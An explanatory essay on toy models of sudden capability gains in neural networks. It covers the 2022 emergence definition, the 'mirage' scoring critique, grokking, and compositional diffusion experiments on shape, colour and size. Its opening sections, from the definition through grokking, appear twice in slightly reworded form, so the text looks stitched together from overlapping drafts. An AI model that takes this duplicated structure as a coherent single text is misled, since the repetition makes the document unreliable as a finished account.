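# Toy models of sudden capability gains: percolation, composed concepts and hidden capabilities

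## What sudden onset means and how small experiments study it

Sudden onset is a pattern in which a neural network's score on a task stays near zero, or at the level of guessing, over a long stretch of training or across a range of model sizes, and then rises fast. Many papers call this emergence. It drew wide attention in 2022, when researchers collected dozens of examples from large language models but had few convincing explanations for why the jumps occurred where they did.

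Sudden capability gains are hard to explain by studying large models, because training one is expensive and nobody has a full inventory of the text it learned from. Some researchers therefore use toy models, which are small, fully controlled experiments or equations that isolate one mechanism. The networks in these experiments learn from simple pictures of circles and triangles, or from sentences in an invented language. This work has produced three explanations. The first is that a task may need several skills at once, so the score stays low until the network learns the last of them. The second, borrowed from the physics of percolation, is that separate facts about which things have which properties link up into one connected whole once there are enough of them. The third is that the network may have had the ability for some time before ordinary prompts could bring it out.

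### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the trend in smaller models. This claim was surprising because a language model's average error in predicting text falls so regularly with scale that a curve called a scaling law fits it over more than seven orders of magnitude.

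Arithmetic is the simplest of their examples. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models, includes one on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, score close to zero. The score first rises clearly above that level at 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise comes at 68 billion.

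*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that GPT-3 models got 1% of three-digit addition problems right with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The onset can mean the size at which the score starts to rise from near zero or the size at which the model becomes reasonably good at the task, and here those sizes differ by a factor of more than ten. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these scores cannot show how steeply accuracy rises between those sizes.

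The Word in Context test, another of the 2022 examples, shows why the jumps were hard to foresee. In this test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind as GPT-3, and it beat chance without the proposed change.

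Researchers disagree about what "emergence" means and whether the sudden gains it is used to describe are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but climbs smoothly under a finer one. Some researchers hold that the choice of score produces the jumps. Krakauer and colleagues object that emergence in physics means a system has come to allow a new and simpler description, which need not happen abruptly. For example, physicists can describe a fluid by its pressure and mass instead of the motion of every molecule. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the word but requires more than a jump, including evidence that the network has learned some underlying structure of the data. The term "sudden onset" has the advantage of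 describing only the shape of the curve.

### Training time, data and model size

A curve that jumps may be plotted against training time, measured in updates to a single network; the amount of data, measured in examples the network has learned from; or model size, measured in parameters. A curve over model size needs a separately trained network for every point.

Wei and colleagues plotted scores against the number of parameters and against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute grows with both the size of the network and the number of examples processed. For most of the models they covered, compute rose roughly in step with size, and the two sets of curves look alike. They did not plot scores against the amount of data, because many developers trained every size in a model family on the same number of examples. The 2022 claim is therefore about differences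 between finished models of different sizes.

Size alone does not determine whether a model has an ability, though. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or design details may explain the difference. They add that nobody had tested these factors separately because the computing would cost too much.

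Most toy studies keep the size of the network fixed and either track its behavior during training or change the training data and train again. Extra measurements take little compute, so the resulting curves have no gap comparable to the one between 13 and 175 billion parameters. However, these studies mostly vary training time and data, while the 2022 claim concerned model size.

### The two kinds of network

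The language experiments use a transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, combines information from earlier positions using a mechanism called attention, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the fire was", it might give "large" a probability of 5%. If the next token in the training text is "large", the loss, which measures the prediction error, is the negative logarithm of 0.05, or about 3.0. At 50% it would be about 0.7. Each training step computes the average loss over a batch of text and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. To write text, the trained network picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

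The image experiments use a conditional diffusion model. During training, a program takes a picture and adds random noise to it. The network receives the noisy picture, a number *t* for how much noise there is, and a description *V* of what the picture contains, and it has to predict the noise. In symbols, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, V)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, x_t is the noisy picture and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the process starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise bit by bit until a clean image is left. The description makes the model conditional: it steers the process towards, say, a red circle.

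Commercial image generators take that description as ordinary text. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, replaced the text with three binary digits for shape, colour and size, so that 000 stands for a large red circle. They did this because the part of a generator that processes text may mix up these properties, and that failure would look like a failure to draw. Each of their pictures is 28 by 28 pixels and contains one object. The papers call an independent property, such as colour or size, a concept.

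### Checkpoints, seeds and unseen combinations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters at one moment in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can test the network as it was at step 1,000, step 2,000 and so on, even with tests they devised later.

A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which sets the network's initial parameters and, typically, the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are the same experiment repeated with different random choices. Lubana and colleagues average their results over three seeds, while Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, plot five runs separately in the experiment where timing matters most. Averaging can hide sudden jumps, because if each run jumps at a different moment, the average rises gradually.

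The choice of test examples matters even more. An in-distribution test uses the same kinds of example as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses a kind that the training data lack. Park and colleagues trained their image models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. A network that had only stored its training pictures would fail this test, because success requires changing size and colour independently. In these studies, "out-of-distribution" nearly always means an unseen combination of familiar parts, rather than new colours or shapes such as a green hexagon.

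### Fresh samples and grokking

Grokking is an older and better-known kind of delayed jump. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table, with 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, covered division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around at the end. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it wasn't told that 5 comes after 4, and it trained repeatedly on a random half of the entries. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little progress until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get those right too.

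The network fitted its training set first and took about a thousand times as many training steps to find the general rule. The experimenters had made this an extreme case by leaving out weight decay, a common technique that speeds up generalisation. The training and test scores tend to rise together when the training set is large, but the delay grows quickly as the set shrinks. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of a table of permutations of five objects, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and made it disappear on arithmetic-like data. They trace it to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the network's parameters.

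A sudden rise on a test could therefore be just grokking. Lubana and colleagues guard against this with online learning, in which every training step uses freshly generated examples and the same example is unlikely to appear twice. The network then has no fixed training set to fit first, and there is no difference between training and test examples of the same kind, so explanations of grokking that start from a perfectly memorised training set do not apply. I don't think this rules out every kind of memorisation, because pairs of words still recur across sentences and the network can store those.

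## What sudden onset means and how small experiments study it

Sudden onset is when a neural network's score on a task stays near zero or at chance level over a long stretch of training, or across a range of model sizes, and then rises fast. Many papers call this emergence. It drew wide attention in 2022, when researchers collected dozens of examples from large language models but had few convincing explanations for where the jumps occurred.

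Sudden gains are hard to explain by studying large models, because training one is expensive and nobody has a full inventory of the text it learned from. Some researchers therefore use toy models, which are small, fully controlled experiments or equations that isolate one mechanism. The networks in these experiments learn from simple pictures of circles and triangles, or from sentences in an invented language. This work has produced three explanations. First, a task may need several skills at once, so the score stays low until the network has learned the last of them. Second, as in the physics of percolation, separate facts about which things have which properties may link into one connected whole once there are enough of them. Third, the network may have the ability for some time before ordinary prompts can bring it out.

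### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. This claim was surprising because a language model's average error in predicting text falls so regularly with scale that researchers can fit a curve to it, called a scaling law, over more than seven orders of magnitude.

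Arithmetic is the simplest of their examples. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models, includes one on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, score close to zero on this test. Scores first rise clearly above that level at 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for GPT-3, and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

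*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The onset can mean the size at which the score first rises clearly above zero or the size at which the model becomes good at the task, and here the second is more than ten times the first. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these scores cannot show how steeply accuracy rises between those sizes.

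Another 2022 example shows why the jumps were hard to foresee. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective caused the poor results, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind as GPT-3, and it beat chance without the proposed change.

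Some researchers question the term "emergence" or whether the jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but climbs smoothly under a finer one, and some researchers hold that the choice of score produces the jumps. Krakauer and colleagues object that in physics, emergence means that a system can be described in a new and simpler way, as when a fluid is described by its pressure and mass instead of the motion of every molecule, and this change need not be abrupt. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, keep the word but require more than a jump, including evidence that the network has learned some underlying structure of the data. The term "sudden onset" is useful because it describes only the shape of the curve.

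### Training time, data and model size

Researchers can plot a jump in capability against training time, amount of data or model size. Training time is the number of updates a single network has gone through, and the amount of data is the number of examples it has learned from. Model size is the number of parameters, so a curve over model size needs a separately trained network for every point.

Wei and colleagues plotted scores against the number of parameters and against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute grows with both the size of the network and the number of examples it processes. For most of the models they covered, compute rose roughly in step with size, and the two sets of curves look alike. They did not plot scores against the amount of data, because many developers trained every size in a model family on the same number of examples.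 The 2022 claim is therefore about differences between finished models of different sizes.

Size alone does not explain these gains, though. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or design details may be responsible, but say that nobody had tested the differences one at a time, because the computing would cost too much.

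Toy studies can take frequent measurements with little compute, so their curves have no gap like the one between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Most keep the network's size fixed and either follow it through training or change the training data and train again. This makes them a less direct test of the 2022 claim, which was about model size.

### The two kinds of network

The language experiments use a transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier positions. After "the fire was", it might give "large" a probability of 5%. If the next token in the training text is "large", the prediction's error, called the loss,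 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, or about 3.0. At a probability of 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. Each training step computes the average loss over a batch of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. To write text, the trained network picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

The image experiments use a conditional diffusion model. During training, a program takes a picture and adds random noise to it. The network receives the noisy picture, a number *t* for how much noise there is, and a description *V* of what the picture contains, and it has to predict the noise. In symbols, training minimises the average of

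‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, V)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, x_t is the noisy picture and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the process starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise bit by bit until a clean image is left. The description makes the model conditional: it steers the process towards, say, a red circle.

Commercial image generators take that description as ordinary text. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) replaced the text with three binary digits for shape, colour and size, because the part of a generator that processes text may fail to keep these properties apart. For example, 000 stands for a large red circle. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels and contains a single object. The papers call an independent property, such as colour or size, a concept.

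### Checkpoints, seeds and unseen combinations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters at one moment in training. A series of checkpoints lets researchers test the network as it was at step 1,000, step 2,000 and so on, even with tests they thought of after training.

A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which determines the network's initial parameters and, typically, the order of its examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds therefore differ only by chance. Lubana and colleagues average their results over three seeds, while Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, plot five runs separately when they compare ways of prompting. Averaging can hide a sudden jump, because if every run jumps at a different time, the average rises gradually.

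The choice of test examples matters even more. An in-distribution test uses the same kinds of example as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses a kind that the training data lack. Park and colleagues trained their image models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and then asked for small blue circles. The training data included small circles and blue circles, but none that were both. A network that had only stored its training pictures would fail this test, because passing requires changing size and colour independently. In these studies, "out-of-distribution" nearly always means only an unseen combination of familiar parts.

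### Fresh samples and grokking

Grokking is another well-known kind of delayed jump. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table, with 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, covered division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around at the end. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, and trained repeatedly on a random half of the entries. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made very little progress until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get those entries right too.

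The experimenters deliberately made this an extreme case by leaving out weight decay, a common technique that helps networks generalise. The two scores tend to rise together when the training set is larger, and the delay grows quickly as it shrinks. For a table of permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the entries, removing a further one percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and made it disappear on the kind of data where Power and colleagues had found it. They trace it to a mismatch between how the training error and the test error depend on the overall size of the network's parameters.

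A sudden rise on a test could thus just be grokking. Lubana and colleagues guard against this with online learning, in which every training step uses freshly generated examples and the network is unlikely to see the same one twice. Because the network has no fixed training set to fit first, explanations of grokking that start from a perfectly memorised training set do not apply. The network can still memorise pairs of words, which recur even though whole sentences rarely do. If every step uses the same number of new examples, a curve over training time is also a curve over the amount of data.

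The image studies lack this safeguard. Okawa and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 5,000 pictures for many epochs (passes through the whole set), and they say their late jumps are reminiscent of grokking. Park and colleagues also used a fixed set, with 2,048 pictures per combination, but they distinguish their result from grokking by how they test the network. Grokking experiments usually test on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, while Park and colleagues test on a combination that never appears in the training data. The network therefore faces a different task, but repeated passes over the same pictures might still contribute to the delay.

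### Why the data are artificial

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the data-generating process, the set of rules that produces the training examples. They therefore know every rule and can measure separately whether the network has learned it. In the invented language, one check tests whether a sentence from the network follows the grammar, and another tests whether its words may go together. A sentence about a tall telephone that slowly walks to a building passes only the grammar check. When the score on some other task jumps, the researchers can see which rules the network had learned by then. For the pictures, auxiliary networks that recognise shape, colour and size do the scoring.

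Artificial data also let researchers control what the network never sees. They can exclude small blue circles from a training set by never drawing any, but they can't be sure that a large collection of web text lacks a given combination of ideas. In 2022, Wei and colleagues suggested this kind of work, in which researchers would build an artificial task from several sub-tasks and measure how each sub-task improves with scale and whether together they make the whole task possible.

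Okawa and colleagues compare their method to the use of mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, where a simple organism yields hypotheses to test on the human brain. They warn that, as in neuroscience, such findings do not carry over directly, in this case to large generative models. The 2022 examples compare separate models of different sizes, while a toy study usually follows one small network through its training. Lubana and colleagues also trained their network directly on unscrambling sentences, in about a tenth of its training examples, whereas developers had not explicitly included the 2022 tasks in the training of the large models. Only evidence from large models can settle whether the mechanisms at work in the small networks also produce the jumps in large ones.

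## Image models that combine shape, colour and size

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea that a capability appears suddenly when a task needs several skills at once. Their pictures have only three properties (shape, colour and size), so the researchers could follow each one separately throughout training.

### Eight combinations, four of them in training

Each picture shows a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or concept classes. Okawa and colleagues arrange the classes in a concept graph, with a line between any two classes that differ in exactly one property. The graph is a cube with one class at each corner.

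The 5,000 training pictures came from four of the corners: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. These four classes are the minimum for learning to change each property, because the last three each differ from a large red circle in only one property. The paper's wording for some classes does not match its binary codes, so this list follows the codes, which fit the results.

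The concept distance between two classes is the number of properties in which they differ. For an unseen class, the relevant distance is to the nearest training class. Large blue triangles, small red triangles and small blue circles are at distance 1. Small blue triangles are at distance 2, because every training picture differs from them in at least two properties.

After each epoch, the network generated 50 pictures for each class, and three simple classifiers, called probes, classified their shape, colour and size. The probes made no mistakes on test pictures from the original data set. The researchers multiplied the three results, so a picture counts only if all three properties are right. Random guessing would score about 12.5%, while a network that drew perfect small triangles but always made them red would score zero on small blue triangles.

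### The order in which combinations appeared

By the fourth epoch, the network drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but its colours remained heavily biased towards red until about the tenth. Around epoch 20 it learned to draw blue objects in the unseen classes at distance 1, and around epoch 40 it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. Okawa and colleagues found that the network learned classes in the same order of distance when they added a fourth property, a black or white background, and when they removed its attention mechanism.

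They attribute the model's slowness to learn blue to the colour's rarity in the training data. Rarity can't be the full explanation if the four classes contributed similar numbers of pictures, because triangles and small objects also appear in only one class each. Park and colleagues later found that how fast a network learns a property also depends on the concept signal, which is how strongly the pictures change when that property changes.

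Distance is a rough guide too. Okawa and colleagues call it a null model because it treats a change of shape and a change of colour as equal steps. They flipped the cube in two ways, moving the training classes to different corners but keeping all the distances the same. The network drew every class correctly with one of the flipped sets, but with the other it drew triangles when the prompt asked for small circles. Generalisation therefore depends on which values the network has seen together, as well as on how many properties have to change.

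### A formula for the wait

Okawa and colleagues explain the late jump with a small probability model. In this model, a combined task needs *n* basic abilities. At each training step, the network has a probability *p* of learning each ability it still lacks, independently of the others, and it never forgets one.

The probability that the network still lacks a given ability after *t* steps is (1 − p)^t, so the probability that it has the ability is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The combined task requires all *n*. Because the abilities are independent, their probabilities multiply:

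P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

This is a product rule: the probability of success on the whole is the product of the probabilities for the parts. To find the critical time t* at which P reaches some chosen level P*, take the *n*th root of both sides, which gives 1 − (1 − p)^t = P*^(1/n). Rearranging and taking logarithms then gives

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole step. The table below shows what the formula implies when *p* is 0.01. The numbers are arithmetic rather than measurements, and each is rounded separately.

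| Abilities needed (n) | Steps to reach 10% | Steps to reach 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 | 296 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 | 306 |

Each tenfold increase in *n* adds a little under 230 steps to the wait for 90% success, so the delay grows with the logarithm of *n*. The number of possible combinations grows much faster. Ten properties with two values each give 1,024 combinations, yet the wait for a task that needs all ten abilities is only about twice the wait for one. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a network that keeps training and picks up several basic abilities will undergo an "explosion of capabilities".

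They also claim that learning becomes much sharper as *n* grows, which is wrong when measured in training steps. The rise from 10% to 90% lengthens from 219 steps when *n* is 1 to 306 when *n* is 100, and levels off at about 307 for larger *n*. It gets shorter only as a share of the total time to reach 90%, falling from 95% of 229 steps to 45% of 682. With one ability, there is hardly any flat stretch before the rise, and combining abilities in this model mainly adds one. The curve would look steeper on a logarithmic axis, which researchers commonly use for model size and training compute, because going from 10% to 90% multiplies the elapsed time by about 22 when *n* is 1 and by only 1.8 when *n* is 100.

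The logarithm also depends on the formula's assumption that the probability of lacking an ability decays exponentially, shrinking by a fixed percentage at every step. Errors in language models usually fall more slowly than this as the models grow, following a power law. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) works out that case. If the error on one part falls in proportion to λ^(−α), where λ is the scale of the model, then requiring *k* correct parts multiplies the scale needed by roughly k^(1/α). With an α of 0.5, a task with ten parts would need about 100 times the scale of a task with one. The mild delay in the formula of Okawa and colleagues therefore applies to training time under exponential learning, not to model size.

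### A product or one late concept

Okawa and colleagues argue that the sudden rise occurs because progress on each concept multiplies, a hypothesis they call multiplicative emergence. However, the toy model can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the combined task becomes possible when the last ability appears. In any single run of the model, each ability switches from absent to present at one step, and the smooth curve of P is the average over many such runs.

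The two ideas differ when a network has partial abilities. Suppose it gets each of the three properties right 70% of the time, with independent errors. It would then get all three right 34% of the time. If it improved to 90% on each property, it would get all three right 73% of the time. In a real product effect, modest gains on each property would produce a large gain in the combined score in this way.

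The measured curves for small blue triangles look more like a single bottleneck. The network became good at changing colour only in the final stage of training, well after it had learned shape and size. Once shape and size are close to 100%, the product of the three results nearly equals the colour result, so the late jump in the combined score mostly reflects the late jump in colour. Okawa and colleagues describe colour as the bottleneck here, and they found that shape was the bottleneck for small red triangles. The product explains why getting shape and size right did not raise the combined score earlier, but not why colour improved when it did.

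The score is also defined as the product of the three results. Testing the product rule would require comparing the share of pictures with all three properties right against the product of the three separate shares. These would match only if mistakes in colour, shape and size occurred independently across the 50 pictures. The paper does not make this comparison, but it does plot the multiplied score beside the sum of the three results, which rises more smoothly.

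The timing raises a bigger problem for the assumption of independent abilities. Around epoch 20, the network could already draw large blue triangles, small blue circles and small red triangles, but it took another 20 epochs to draw small blue triangles. If changing an object's colour to blue were one ability that the network learned once and kept, small blue triangles should have followed almost immediately. Okawa and colleagues report that, in general, the further a class is from the training data, the later the network can draw it in the rarer colour. The ability to change colour therefore depended on the object's shape and size. One could keep the formula by counting "blue on a small triangle" as a separate ability, but then the network would not be combining abilities to draw a small blue triangle.

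The assumption that the network never forgets is more plausible while the training data stay the same. It failed when Okawa and colleagues later changed the data.

### Whether the score creates the jump

Language model researchers disagree about a similar question of scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score rather than a sudden change in the models.

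Their argument assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly as (N/c)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of *q*, the probability of getting one token right, so *q* is exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability roughly q^L. For an answer of five tokens, a *q* of 50% gives a score of 3%, 80% gives 33% and 95% gives 77%. Steady improvement on single tokens therefore appears as a flat stretch followed by a rise. This is the same product rule as before, with tokens in place of concepts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but say the approximation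 gives curves that look like the published ones.

Improvement looks gradual under a score that gives partial credit, such as token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If each of an answer's *L* tokens is correct with probability *q*, the expected distance is about *L*(1 − *q*), which falls linearly as *q* rises. Small test sets can also make gains look sudden, because a test with 100 questions cannot reliably distinguish a model that is right 0.2% of the time from one that is never right.

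Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits, but edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. After generating more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest models were better than chance on exact accuracy, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as q^L predicts.

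They then found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier list had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under only two scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade has a threshold, even though it involves no long answer. The model gets 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

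Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of pictures whose error fell below a cutoff rose suddenly for some cutoffs. Networks that recognise handwritten characters gave similar curves when success required several correct answers in a row. These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that large language models might still have emergent abilities.

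### Replies to the mirage argument

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks only the exact answer matters. He argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He accepts that a smoothly improving score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when exact accuracy will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

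The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts that many sudden gains disappear when performance is scored differently. But it argues that real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, often require many correct steps in sequence, and that people may not know how to break a task into predictable parts before they have solved it. In that case, a smooth curve for each part is of little use for forecasting.

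Okawa and colleagues take a similar view of their own data. They describe the added score as "deceptively suggesting smooth progress", since a small red triangle is still a failure when the prompt asked for a blue one. Schaeffer and colleagues would instead regard the multiplied score as misleading. The two groups agree on the mathematics, and Okawa and colleagues cite the mirage paper as making a similar claim. The groups differ over whether to call the result a real gain in capability, and the answer depends on whether one wants to know what the network can do or how it is changing.

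A separate objection is that some jumps remain when the score is changed. Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence, but they called this an incomplete explanation. They noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, and that the scoring method does not explain why the intermediate steps of a long problem suddenly become better than random. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists other tasks on which jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet.

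Later work by some of the same researchers also weakens the claim that a continuous score makes progress predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer with the listed wrong answers, only about 40% of the questions still showed a correlation that strong. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because a model's score also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option, and that fluctuates as models grow.

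More recent results are mixed. Alpay and Alakkad asked a panel of language models for answers with several fields, all of which had to be correct. The exact score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly, as the mirage argument predicts. However, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes abrupt switches in behaviour during training that remain visible in the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

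Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is not evidence of an equally sudden change in the model. Their critics showed that partial credit does not remove every jump, and that it may not help predict when a model will complete a whole task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the second point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense, because the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which scores will jump or when.

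The image experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers knew the parts in advance. Replacing the product with a sum makes the curve smoother, but the choice between them can't explain the late rise in colour, which is scored on its own. However, a probe that sorts pictures into red and blue also has a threshold, so it could register a jump even if the network's triangles changed gradually from red through purple to blue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends checks before anyone claims emergence, including a continuous score, different prompts and a search for internal measurements that change before the visible jump.

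### Rare examples and a failed repair

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300, and found that the network quickly learned to change colour once the set had about 10. When they did the same with large red triangles, the network learned to change shape only after the number passed a critical threshold. In both cases, the network needed more examples for unseen combinations than for those in the training set.

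They suggest that this could be useful for safety. Developers sometimes remove harmful pictures from training data to stop a model learning to produce them, but it is practically impossible to find every one. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept, an imperfect filter could be enough. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't establish a safe number for a real model. The threshold differed between colour and shape even in this simple setting, and 10 examples is a very low limit for a filter to meet. A threshold measured after a fixed amount of training might also fall with more training, since the same study found that networks learn rare properties late.

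In another experiment, the network trained on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so every small object in its training data was a triangle. When prompted for a small circle, it drew a small triangle.

The researchers tried to fix this by fine-tuning the trained network, which means training it further on additional examples. They added large blue triangles and kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) as high as in the original training, but the network still drew small triangles instead of small circles. When they added small circles directly, the new examples overwrote what the network had learned.

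Okawa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is generally insufficient for teaching a network new capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The failure with large blue triangles is unsurprising, because those pictures contain no small object that isn't a triangle, so nothing in them requires the network to separate size from shape. The forgetting is more informative, because it shows that the toy formula's assumption that learning is permanent can fail when the data change. But the evidence comes from a few attempts on one kind of small network. The failure also depended on the particular values, since one of two flipped versions of the same training set produced correct pictures for every class.

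### Photographs of faces and scenes with several objects

To see whether the pattern holds outside geometric shapes, Okawa and colleagues trained image models on 15,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The three properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. Scores again rose first for combinations at distance 1 and then for those at distance 2.

The replication is only partial. One unseen combination at distance 1 improved before the combinations in the training set did, which the simple order does not allow. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the data, and the network did learn to generate female faces faster than male ones. Some combinations never reached 100%, which they put down to limited training time. Another possible cause is the classifiers that judged the faces, which were 96% accurate on gender, 86% on smiling and 95%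 on hair colour. If their errors were independent, even perfect pictures would score only about 78%.

As their comparison to laboratory animals suggests, Okawa and colleagues present the experiment as a way to generate hypotheses and find factors to vary in larger models, such as how often a concept occurs in the data.

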